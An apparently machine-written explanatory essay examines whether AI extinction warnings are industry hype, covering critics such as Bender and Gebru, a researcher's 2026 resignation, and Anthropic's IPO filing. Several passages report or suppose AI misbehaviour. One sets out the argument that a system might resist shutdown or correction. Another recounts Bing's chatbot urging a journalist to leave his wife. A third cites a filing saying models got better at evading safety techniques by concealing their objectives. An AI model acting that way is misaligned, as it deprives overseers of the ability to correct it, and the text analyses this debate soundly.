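# The claim that AI extinction warnings are industry hype and that language models only generate statistical patterns

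## The warnings and the accusation of hype

Since 2023, many of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have said publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Critics reply that these warnings are hype, meaning exaggerated claims that bring attention, money or status to whoever makes them. Many of these critics also argue that language models only reproduce statistical patterns in text and could never do what the warnings describe, and that talk of extinction hides the damage AI already does.

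A language model is a neural network (a very large, adjustable mathematical function) that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models that the companies trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

### What the warnings describe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides of the debate switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" without making clear whether they mean different things. Their examples include Joy Buolamwini, who criticises the focus on existential risk, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warns of it. Because the public argument is mostly about extinction,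 they propose interpreting "existential risk" as the risk of extinction, while noting that the philosopher Toby Ord also includes an irreversible dystopia.

Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes to such an outcome. One is accident and misuse, which does not require a machine with aims of its own. They cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers showed how easily a system for designing medicines could instead generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known agent. Similar methods might yield pathogens. Language models add to the concern because they can explain expert knowledge to people who lack it, at a time when gene synthesis is getting cheaper.

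The other route does require one, and the argument for it has several steps:

- Developers struggle to specify exactly what they want, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.
- Whatever final goal a system ends up with, some intermediate goals will serve it: staying in operation, gathering resources, becoming more capable, keeping the goal unchanged. Bostrom's name for this is instrumental convergence.
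- A system that can improve its own design might repeat the improvement until it far exceeds human intelligence.
- When the developers notice that something is wrong and try to correct the system or shut it down, it has a reason to resist, and by then it may be able to win.

A critic can attack any of these steps. But a critic who demolishes all four has not yet touched the bioweapon.

### The warnings up to 2023

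The mathematician I. J. Good described the self-improvement step in 1965, when no company had self-improving AI to sell. The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined it with instrumental convergence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and most later versions of the argument derive from his.

These fears then helped to create the companies. Richard Seymour, himself a critic, writes in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that they were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Elon Musk, an early investor, constantly warned of the threat. Dario Amodei, who became a vice president at OpenAI and later founded Anthropic, was close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good and whose forums had long discussed the probability of doom. The fears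 existed before these companies did, which counts against the simplest form of the accusation, that companies invented them to sell products, though the companies may still have found them useful later.

Two public letters brought the warnings to a wide audience. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human existence, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They also wanted auditing, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to tell synthetic media from real.

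The second letter, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023, was a single sentence stating that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, also lists Amodei and executives from Microsoft and Google, and notes Meta's absence. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers kept the text short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks.

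### The accusation takes shape

The first footnote of the pause letter cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which gave critics their best-known phrase for a language model. A "stochastic parrot" strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. The paper's authors did not welcome the citation. They replied on 31 March in DAIR (2023), published on the site of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which one of them, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, had founded. They agreed with the letter's proposal on watermarks, which they had made themselves in 2021, but called the rest "fearmongering and AI hype". They objected that the letter left out the exploitation of workers, mass theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also objected to calling software a "digital mind", because that moves responsibility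 from the builders to the product.

Margaret Mitchell, another author of the paper, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that the letter promoted a narrative that benefited the institute's supporters (the Musk Foundation was a major donor). "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. She was criticizing a non-profit and its funders. The accusation against AI companies themselves became prominent after their chief executives signed the May statement.

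Others were meanwhile making the point about present harms. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton's departure from Google by asking readers to recognise science fiction "dressed up as science". In June the journal *Nature* ran an editorial against talk of an AI doomsday. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors thought such talk feeds a race between nations, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. They also thought it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Price and Connelly (2023) answered the editors in July in *Nature and the Machines*, complaining that such critics wanted to push the question aside or into the distant future.

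Alex Hanna, a sociologist at Gebru's institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist and co-author of the parrots paper, made the fullest early statement of the claim in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argued that corporate laboratories use pseudoscientific reports to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios, while wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software are already happening. They also wrote that language models do not understand the text they produce, and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that returns stock answers to any question.

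### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. In a thread on X he wrote that Anthropic and his former employer OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish translation, he anticipated the accusation of hype and denied that the fear was a marketing stunt. He wrote that executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press and admit their fears in private. To explain why such people keep building, he said that many at OpenAI had never absorbed the danger, while people at Anthropic understood it well but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they expected nobody else to act responsibly.

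Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he admitted the company had no plan yet. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post and so a weaker source, reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

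Little of this was new. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts at least four earlier departures or mass statements since 2023. Jan Leike's 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's thread passed 100 million within days and drew responses from US senators of both parties. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because public opinion had turned against data centres that spring, and he cautions that a large audience is not evidence that a claim is true. The thread also followed a summer in which AI agents (language models running in a loop with tools) had broken into outside companies' systems. Futrelle (2026) argues in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an essay in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, that those incidents were reason enough to stop dismissing the danger.

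The critics were not persuaded, though they disagreed about what was wrong. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic of language models, responded almost at once in *Two dire warnings* (Marcus, 2026). He thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him calling the account "disconcerting (and plausible)" as a view of how the laboratories think.

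Seymour was harsher about the theory but more generous to Coxon and Hubinger, whose sincerity he does not doubt. He argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that the warnings rest on mistaking a convenient description of a program's behaviour for a cause inside the program. He calls the warnings "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that relies on a seller's own inflated claims. In his account, even sincere warnings help sell the technology, because the risk becomes the reason conscientious people must build it before worse people do.

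On the same day, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, by the technology critic Paris Marx (2026), emphasised publicity and investors and named environmental damage as the greater threat. Gebru told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that the companies were attempting regulatory capture, in which firms shape their own regulation to their advantage. She returned to the subject in November in a podcast episode, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026). There she also discussed the behaviour of technology executives, explained what language models are and criticised the environmental impact of data centres. That month, in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA*, an interviewer asked Bender whether the apocalyptic warnings were an economic strategy, and she said yes. She said that people who predict doom and people who predict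 paradise tell the same story: an all-powerful machine is inevitable and close, so customers had better buy it soon.

### Five premises

Critics seldom set the accusation out in steps. Written as an argument, it has five premises:

1. AI companies spread the fear of extinction.
2. They gain by spreading it.
3. Language models are pattern generators, systems that only reproduce statistical regularities of their training text.
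4. Pattern generators cannot threaten humanity.
5. Talk of extinction hides the harms that AI does now.

Premises 1 and 2 are about who is giving the warnings. They are a reason to discount what companies say about their own products, but they aren't evidence that the warnings are false. A company can profit from fear of a real danger, as makers of smoke alarms do.

Premises 3 and 4 are about the machines, and the argument needs both. If both hold, warnings about language models are mistaken even when the person issuing them is honest and unpaid. Gebru stated premise 3 when she told The Markup that training teaches these models to search text for patterns and predict words from the words that came before. *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, a September 2026 column on TechCentral.ie, supplies premise 4. Its author assumes Coxon is sincere, but argues that a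 language model cannot decide to wipe out humanity because it has no mind. The same author allows that AI might help people to design terrible weapons, and blames the people. The column therefore defends premise 4 against the idea of machines with goals of their own, but does not rule out extinction through human misuse of AI.

Premise 5 is about public attention, and its truth doesn't depend on whether the danger of extinction is real. A real danger can still draw attention away from other problems, and legislators could go on dealing with fraud and discrimination even if the danger were imaginary. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, denies that governments must choose between addressing immediate risks and preventing extinction. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, he listed misinformation and malicious use among immediate risks and asked governments to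 confront the threat to human existence as well. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, thinks governments do face that choice. In a passage quoted by Prospect, he writes that if regulators plan for a fantasy, "we lose sight of where the real power lies".

These three lines of argument are independent, so evidence for one does little to support the others. For example, a leaked memo showing that a company had inflated its warnings would not be evidence about how neural networks work, and an experiment on what a model represents internally could not show where newspapers direct their readers' attention.

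### Who makes the accusation, and what they want

*AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023) observed that factions with different motives have fought over AI risk from the start. Some fear the far future, some are alarmed by today's chatbots and deepfakes, and some are thinking of business revenue. People who call the warnings hype are also divided, and they want different laws.

Bender, Hanna and Gebru want more regulation of companies. In 2023 Bender, Gebru and their co-authors on the parrots paper asked for builders to be required to disclose training data and model designs, and to be held accountable for what their products produce. Bender's list in El Español covers privacy, fraud, disinformation, cybercrime and environmental rules for data centres. Gebru wants liability under existing laws. These scholars' argument relies heavily on premise 5, because they believe the public is neglecting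 the harms they study.

Some people in industry and government want less regulation, including Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, David Sacks, the investor who advised President Trump on AI, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia. Nick Clegg took a similar position as Meta's president of global affairs. Swoboda and colleagues report that he was sceptical of futuristic predictions and thought current problems deserved full attention. These men's arguments can resemble Gebru's. Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, a year before Gebru made the same charge against the industry, but he was objecting to new rules, while she wanted companies to be held to existing ones. Their views also complicate premise 1, since large firms that sell AI or the chips it runs on have been among those playing down the danger.

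The remaining group consists of computer scientists and other researchers who doubt the forecasts. It includes Marcus; Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, known for their work at Princeton on exaggerated claims about AI; and Cal Newport of Georgetown University. They mainly dispute the predicted speed and reach of progress, and they ask first for better evidence. According to Talking Points Memo, Marcus also complains that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields from which they expect it to come. These criticisms don't commit him to the view that warnings are a marketing device, and The Decoder lists him among the signatories of the 2023 pause letter.

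## What critics mean by hype

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna describe hype as exaggeration combined with urgency. The seller inflates a product or technique and says you must buy or invest in it early or miss out on money, pleasure or market share. Managers hear that competitors will overtake them, teachers that their students will be unprepared for work, and students that employers will pass them over.

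Communication scholars use "hype" to mean something broader than one seller's pitch. Devon Powers defined it in 2012 as a state of anticipation that arises when promotion circulates and that ends in a "crisis of value". Bareis (2026) builds on that definition in *Ask Me Anything*, a study of how ChatGPT became a sensation. He treats hype as a social process in which people stage an emotional promise about something's value and others pass it on. To count as hype, the promise must be both implausible and exaggerated for gain.

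If hype is implausible by definition, calling an extinction warning hype does not refute it. Critics first have to show that the warning is implausible, and calling it hype then adds only a claim about motive.

### Danger as an advertisement

Both definitions fit promises better than threats, since a company whose chief executive says its product may kill everyone hardly seems to be promoting it. The critics reply that danger is evidence of power. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a technology that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle some of your work emails. In December 2022 Elon Musk posted that ChatGPT was "scary good" and, in the next sentence, that dangerously strong AI was not far off. Bareis quotes the post among the early praise for the chatbot, and its praise is hard to separate from its warning.

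Admitting a danger can also make a speaker more believable. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, mentions studies going back to the 1940s in which speakers were more persuasive when they admitted weaknesses in their arguments, especially if the listeners were educated or sceptical.

Frightening stories about AI also spread without paid advertising. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) gives an example from GPT-4's system card, the document in which OpenAI voluntarily described the model's training, failures and safety problems. The card contained a frightening story about GPT-4, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari retold in nearly identical form. OpenAI had left out the human prompts and interventions involved in the episode. Critics can fairly object to that omission whatever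 OpenAI's motive was, because it would lead readers to credit the model with more independence than it had.

These explanations describe how fear could sell AI but don't measure whether it does. Serazio has studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and reports themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. So companies seem to prefer talking about usefulness when they pay for airtime. If extinction warnings sell AI, they probably do so through interviews, essays and system cards, which are more likely to reach investors, officials and possible recruits than people choosing a chatbot.

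### Criti-hype and wishful worries

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 post, which Vice later discussed in a podcast, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI in the United States, stresses that criti-hype both relies on a seller's hype and feeds it. Suppose a start-up announces that its software can read minds. A critic who believes the announcement and writes an article about the end of private thought gives the start-up excellent publicity.

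Vinsel also criticises academics. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which he complains that scholars who publicly deplore the harms of technology often study the latest hyped inventions, which are not yet widely used and cannot be causing those harms. In the argument about extinction, Seymour and others apply Vinsel's term to people inside AI companies. This is reasonable because an employee's warning can depend on the company's claims about its product as heavily as a professor's can. But the charge is more serious against a chief executive, who may gain from being believed, than against a professor who naively believes a press release.

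The related phrase "wishful worries" comes from David Brock, who in 2019 described them as problems that it would be nice to have, unlike "the actual agonies of the present". The technology blog The Technium gives human cloning as an example. Entire academic departments study the ethics of altering and copying human beings, though there are no human clones. The Technium considers some worry of this kind necessary, but objects when governments begin to write laws without evidence of actual harm.

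*To Be, Or Not To Be?* describes how early drafts of the EU's AI Act treated emotion AI (software sold as able to detect people's feelings) mainly as a way to manipulate emotions on a mass scale. Campaigners then persuaded the drafters to focus on the harm such software already does. Regulating an imagined version of a technology can leave people unprotected from the real one, for example when employers use it in hiring.

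Brock's phrase only partly fits extinction. A product so powerful that it might escape control could be a nice problem for a company to have, since the company would first have had to build something extraordinarily capable, but it would be a bad problem for everyone else. The rule about waiting for harm also doesn't work for extinction. A parliament can wait for the first cases of discrimination before it legislates, but to prevent extinction it has to look for evidence of earlier steps, such as a dangerous ability or a system that resists correction, and ask who produced that evidence and how.

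### Salvation and doom

Bender and Hanna open their book with a forum in the US Senate in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone present for their p(doom), or estimate of the probability that AI will bring catastrophe, and their p(hope). Answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Hanna told the broadcaster KQED that she found the question very weird. In the book, she and Bender call the language of p(doom) "a ruse" that keeps people in awe of the technology and distracts them from daily harms.

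These critics count both the rosy scenarios and the terrible ones as AI hype. Whether a seller invokes the helpful ship's computer from *Star Trek* or the murderous HAL 9000 from *2001*, the audience imagines a machine with a mind. They think both sides share a premise, which the podcast site Voices of VR summarises as the belief that AI is all-powerful and completely inevitable. They also doubt that the people who predict doom care about humanity as much as they claim. In a passage that Eye magazine quotes, they write that such people should be building political support for decarbonisation, but that there is instead a rush towards larger models that use more energy.

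The claim that those who promise salvation and those who predict doom share a premise is half right. Both groups believe AI could become enormously powerful, but they don't all believe its development is inevitable. People who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause presumably thought that developers could stop. The agreement about power doesn't make the warnings a sales pitch. An oil company and a climate scientist also agree that there is a lot of oil in the ground, and the scientist isn't selling it. Whether AI could become that powerful depends on what the machines can do, and the agreement isn't evidence either way.

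The range from 0 to 90 per cent supports Bender and Hanna's contempt for the numbers, because people with a common method for estimating the risk would not differ by that much. But it does not support the estimate of 0, which came from the same exercise. Bender and Hanna's point about energy is strongest against people who warn about AI while building it, and weaker against those who warn about it and want development to stop.

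### Doom trolling

Cal Newport objects to how AI companies behave. In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on AI that might keep improving itself until people lose control of it. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport asks readers to imagine Ford releasing a slick paper saying that its F-150 pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that Ford can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He calls this style of publicity "doom trolling".

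He then argues that if the companies believe their products might destroy the economy or the species, the only moral response is to stop immediately and use all their resources to stop the other laboratories. If they don't believe it, he says, they are making millions of people anxious to enrich a small number of shareholders.

One reader commented on the post that the same could have been written about fossil fuel companies in the 1970s, which knew their business endangered humanity and carried on. So a company can believe its product is dangerous and keep making it if the profits are large enough. Another reader objected that the oil companies concealed the harm, whereas AI companies advertise it. That is true, but it also counts against Newport's proposal that AI companies act like normal makers of consumer products, which explain the benefits, justify the costs and affirm that they intend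 no existential damage. A company that had real grounds for fear and offered only those assurances would look much like the oil companies.

The dilemma also leaves out the motive Coxon attributed to his colleagues at Anthropic, which was to build the technology before less responsible people do. The Ford comparison is partly a joke about this excuse. It may well be a bad reason, but people can sincerely believe a bad reason, so continuing to build doesn't prove that they disbelieve their own warnings.

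### How ChatGPT became a sensation

Bareis examined material from November 2022 to August 2024: the websites of six chatbots, including archived versions; posts, essays and statements by 17 prominent technology figures; and 86 *New York Times* articles that he selected by hand from several hundred search results. He looked for metaphors, stories, cultural references and theatrical staging, and grouped what he found into four components.

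- **Strategic ignorance.** Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge. The opening page of ChatGPT invited visitors to "Ask me anything!", although at that stage the program could not look anything up and often made things up.
- **The weird and eerie.** Reporters and users spread alarm about uncanny behaviour. In the best-known case, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the *Times* journalist Kevin Roose that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife for it.
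- **The battle.** Newspapers described competition between technology companies as an arms race. The *Times* used this language more than the executives did, and Google's Sundar Pichai told the paper that words like "race" sometimes concerned him.
- **Crossing the line of the normal.** Prominent figures spoke of either apocalypse or a near-religious future. Bareis places the two open letters of 2023 here, and argues that they pushed aside questions about who owns the models, the data and the infrastructure.

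The study is good evidence of how the press and the companies talked. Extinction appears as one part of the frenzy, alongside much that is unrelated, and journalists created much of the frenzy. But the study is one scholar's interpretation of one newspaper, with no comparison to technologies that failed to catch on, so it can't establish how much any part contributed. Bareis notes that he did not analyse investment or share prices.

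Bareis's account of motive is weaker. He calls the main promoters "hypers" and likens them to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether what he says is true. Websites and interviews can hardly prove such indifference, and the 17 figures are a mixed group that includes Altman and the head of Microsoft as well as Bostrom, Bengio and Hinton. Bareis also recommends that the public ignore hypers or challenge their standing to speak, arguing that even a reasoned rebuttal brings them attention. If people treated a true warning this way, they would have no way to find out that it was true.

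### Liars, believers and lock sellers

Criti-hype differs from lying and sincere exaggeration in that it depends on the support for a claim rather than on what the speaker believes. A critic can commit it in good faith by basing his fear on a seller's account of the product. Bender and Hanna allow that people who sell AI sometimes seem to believe their own marketing, but they don't think this matters much, because the product sells either way.

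One can test a warning for criti-hype without knowing anyone's motives, by removing every claim that rests only on the seller's word and seeing how much of the warning remains. Nothing remains of an article warning about mind-reading software. I. J. Good's argument about self-improving machines remains because it predates the AI companies, though passing this test does not make it correct.

A warning can be true even when the person giving it profits from it. A locksmith who sends out leaflets about burglars during a wave of burglaries is advertising locks, but the burglars are real, and anyone who doubts it can ask the police. In his reply to Coxon, Serazio accepts that the same could be true of AI. He thinks a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, whether or not anyone intends it, and that the risks can also be real.

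Comparing AI companies to a locksmith who warns about burglary favors the companies in one respect. The locksmith doesn't create the danger, whereas a company that warns about its own product has to explain why it keeps making it. Both profit from their business, which is a good reason to check their claims with someone else.

### Two models held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, saying people might misuse it, for instance to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published the full model that November. Olson writes in The Straits Times that nothing happened except that people became more curious about what OpenAI was building.

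Critics have a good case here. OpenAI predicted danger, people did not notice any resulting harm, and the announcement brought attention. This does not show that OpenAI was insincere. The developers faced a new kind of system, and a nine-month delay is a modest precaution when the risks are uncertain. Still, the warning looks overstated, even if it was honest. It also has little bearing on extinction, because OpenAI was warning about other dangers.

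Anthropic's decision of April 2026 superficially resembled OpenAI's in 2019. The company said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous for general release because it could find flaws in many programs, operating systems and browsers. Some were "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which the software's makers do not yet know about. Anthropic gave access only to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, and started Project Glasswing, in which technology firms would secure their software before a wider release of the model. Anthropic resembled the locksmith more than OpenAI had, because it was offering protection as well as describing a threat.

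Olson called the evidence unsettling. She also pointed to the slick video that came with it, the precedent of GPT-2 and Anthropic's hopes of going public, and conceded that it was difficult to judge the warning without any insight into the model. Outsiders face this difficulty whenever a company withholds a model it considers dangerous, because access to the model is the best way to check the company's claim.

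Altman dismissed the announcement as "fear-based marketing", although he had said in 2023 that "we face existential risk". OpenAI imposed a similar restriction of its own soon afterwards. It may have encountered the same danger or noticed how well the marketing worked, and we can't tell which from the restriction alone.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no model to sell, independently tested Mythos Preview on a simulated cyberattack of 32 steps. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 in later testing. This is a serious ability to carry out long attacks, so Anthropic had not simply invented the danger. The results don't show how the model would perform against a real company whose staff were watching for intruders, whether restricting it was the right response, or why Anthropic made a video. A critic could also accept all of these results and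 still call the extinction warnings hype, because a system that can break into computers is still a long way from one that can exterminate humanity.

### Telling a warning from an advertisement

A warning is easier to test when it is specific. Anthropic's claim that a particular model had found previously unknown flaws in particular kinds of software could turn out to be obviously false. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 named no mechanism or date, so nobody could test it, and a seller could repeat it about any product.

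The claims also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. Software makers can examine a reported flaw in their own code, and a public institute can run its own simulated attack. The story in the GPT-4 system card is harder to check because OpenAI did not tell readers what the humans had done.

A warning also deserves more weight if the speaker gives something up to make it, as Coxon did with his job. Signing a statement requires little sacrifice. A company that keeps a model off the market loses sales, at least for a while, though it may make up for some of that loss in prestige.

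The hardest thing to establish is whether the speaker would have given the warning with nothing to sell. One can check a locksmith's warning about burglary with the police, who don't sell locks. With AI, one can look for people outside the industry who give the same warning, or who gave it before the industry existed. A company also has a better claim to be warning people if it publicises failures that make its model sound unreliable, such as inventing a legal precedent, as prominently as dangers that make it sound formidable, such as finding holes in every operating system.

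## What AI companies gain and lose by warning of extinction

Executives and many employees of AI companies stand to gain or lose money depending on what people believe about AI. According to The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, OpenAI let current and former staff sell up to $30 million of shares each, and more than 600 of them made a total of $6.6 billion. This interest makes their warnings weaker evidence, and a small calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of how much.

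### How a motive weakens a warning

Suppose you think there is a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI threatens human survival, and you then hear a warning from an executive who profits from giving it. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 50 would be dangerous and 950 safe. If he would warn in 90 per cent of the dangerous worlds and 60 per cent of the safe ones, you would hear his warning in 45 dangerous worlds and 570 safe ones. Hearing it would therefore raise your estimate of the danger from 5 per cent to 45 out of 615, or about 7 per cent.

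Suppose a researcher who has nothing to sell and would rather not look foolish warns in half of the 50 dangerous worlds and a tenth of the 950 safe ones. That makes 25 dangerous worlds and 95 safe ones, so if she warns, the chance of danger is 25 out of 120, or about 21 per cent.

The executive is more likely than the researcher to speak up if the danger is real, but his warning barely changes your estimate because he would probably have given it anyway. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a warning is in a dangerous world than in a safe one. His is 1.5 times as likely, and hers is five times as likely. If he would warn equally often in both, your estimate would stay at 5 per cent. It should fall below 5 per cent only if you think companies with dangerous products warn less often than companies with safe ones.

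The same reasoning applies to denials. If a chip seller would dismiss the danger 90 per cent of the time when AI is safe and 80 per cent of the time when it is dangerous, his dismissal would lower a 5 per cent estimate of the chance that AI is dangerous to about 4.5 per cent.

People who disagree about motives therefore disagree mostly about the executive's 60 per cent, which is how likely he would be to warn if there were nothing to fear. That likelihood depends on what he gains and loses by warning.

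### Investors

The gain that critics mention most is investment. The New Republic cites "The Adolescence of Technology", a January 2026 essay in which Amodei described five kinds of existential risk. Seventeen days after it was published, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The magazine calls the essay "a pitch deck too" because investors read in it that this technology is the most consequential in history, that Anthropic is the responsible developer and that China is catching up, all of which are reasons to invest.

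The essay can be read that way, but the timing is poor evidence that it worked. Investors don't usually agree to a deal of that size in 17 days, so most of them had probably decided before the essay appeared. They also had a more ordinary reason to invest, since Anthropic's revenue grew from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to about $3.4 billion in the second.

Scherer, a fellow at the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, makes a broader argument in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*. Like Bender, he thinks that promises and warnings about AI both encourage the belief that it will soon transform the world. He argues that this belief keeps money flowing into a bubble and leads politicians to debate policy on the industry's terms. His example is Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of Silicon Valley who has warned both of 97 million lost jobs and of a threat to the human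 race. Scherer may be right about the effects of this belief. But if promises support it just as well as warnings do, a company that only wants investment can make promises, which are less likely to frighten legislators.

Many companies have gained from AI without warning of extinction. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. During that time, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a *New Yorker* writer that AI is no different from how microwaves work.

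### What Anthropic told its shareholders

In autumn 2026 Anthropic had to describe the danger of human extinction to prospective investors. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published two days after Coxon resigned, asked how the company's lawyers would word the risk. The State of AI, a little-known news site, argued that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss until it had to state its beliefs in a filing to the US securities regulator, signed by its officers.

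Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, published on 26 October, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. It also wrote that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights the company's statement that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

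Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The length proves little, because US law requires companies to disclose risks, and an expert on share offerings told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that long lists are common. Disclosing a risk also makes a company harder to sue if the risk comes true.

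The filing's wording is more informative than its length. According to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic wrote that concerns about existential risk "have been raised" by people inside and outside the company. It did not mention its own chief executive's estimate, reported by Nolan, of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that AI will destroy humanity. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the blogger thezvi, who takes the danger very seriously, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business.

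This is some evidence against the theory that fear attracts investors. If it did, Anthropic would probably make its most frightening claims in the document that investors read most carefully. But lawyers edit a prospectus to avoid claims that might later look misleading, so they may be the reason for its cautious wording.

Critics can find better evidence in the founders' letter to shareholders. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company presents its share offering as a step towards reducing AI's risks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) also reports the suggestion that Anthropic's approach to risk sets it apart from a typical company. Here the danger does help to sell the shares, because it makes a careful developer seem more valuable.

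### The first day of trading

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record IPO. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, their first day on the Nasdaq, and closed at $97.17, up 17 per cent from the offer price, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports the same gain and adds that US share indexes hit seven-month lows.

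Investors had read about extinction and bought anyway. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) calls this both perverse and sensible. If the fears are overblown, the buyers will make money, and if the fears are correct, nobody will be left to regret the purchase. thezvi makes the same joke about bonds, which would perform as well as shares if everyone were dead. The joke bears on the argument about motives because it implies that extinction is one of the least damaging risks for a company to disclose. A shareholder loses more from a lawsuit or a lost customer than from a catastrophe that makes money useless.

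That explains why the warnings didn't put investors off. It is harder to tell whether they attracted investors, but the weeks before the sale suggest they didn't. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the company's expected valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion in late October. Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's public call for slower progress all came in that period. If the warnings raised the valuation, something else lowered it by more, most likely slowing growth. Anthropic's revenue grew 145 per cent in the second quarter and 45 per cent in the third.

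The first-day price is no more reliable as a test, because other news may also have affected it. The National mentions worries about the cost of data centres and Huang's departure from Nvidia, which reinstated him the following week.

### Two incompatible accounts of regulation

The other large gain would be favourable rules, and here the critics contradict each other.

Sacks and LeCun think the warnings are meant to bring about regulation. In their view, frightened legislators write strict rules that leave the companies issuing the warnings with fewer competitors. Complying with safety rules costs roughly the same whatever a company's size, so a company with billions in revenue could easily pay for a $10 million audit (an invented figure) that would ruin a start-up. A licensing system could also shut out developers who give their models away.

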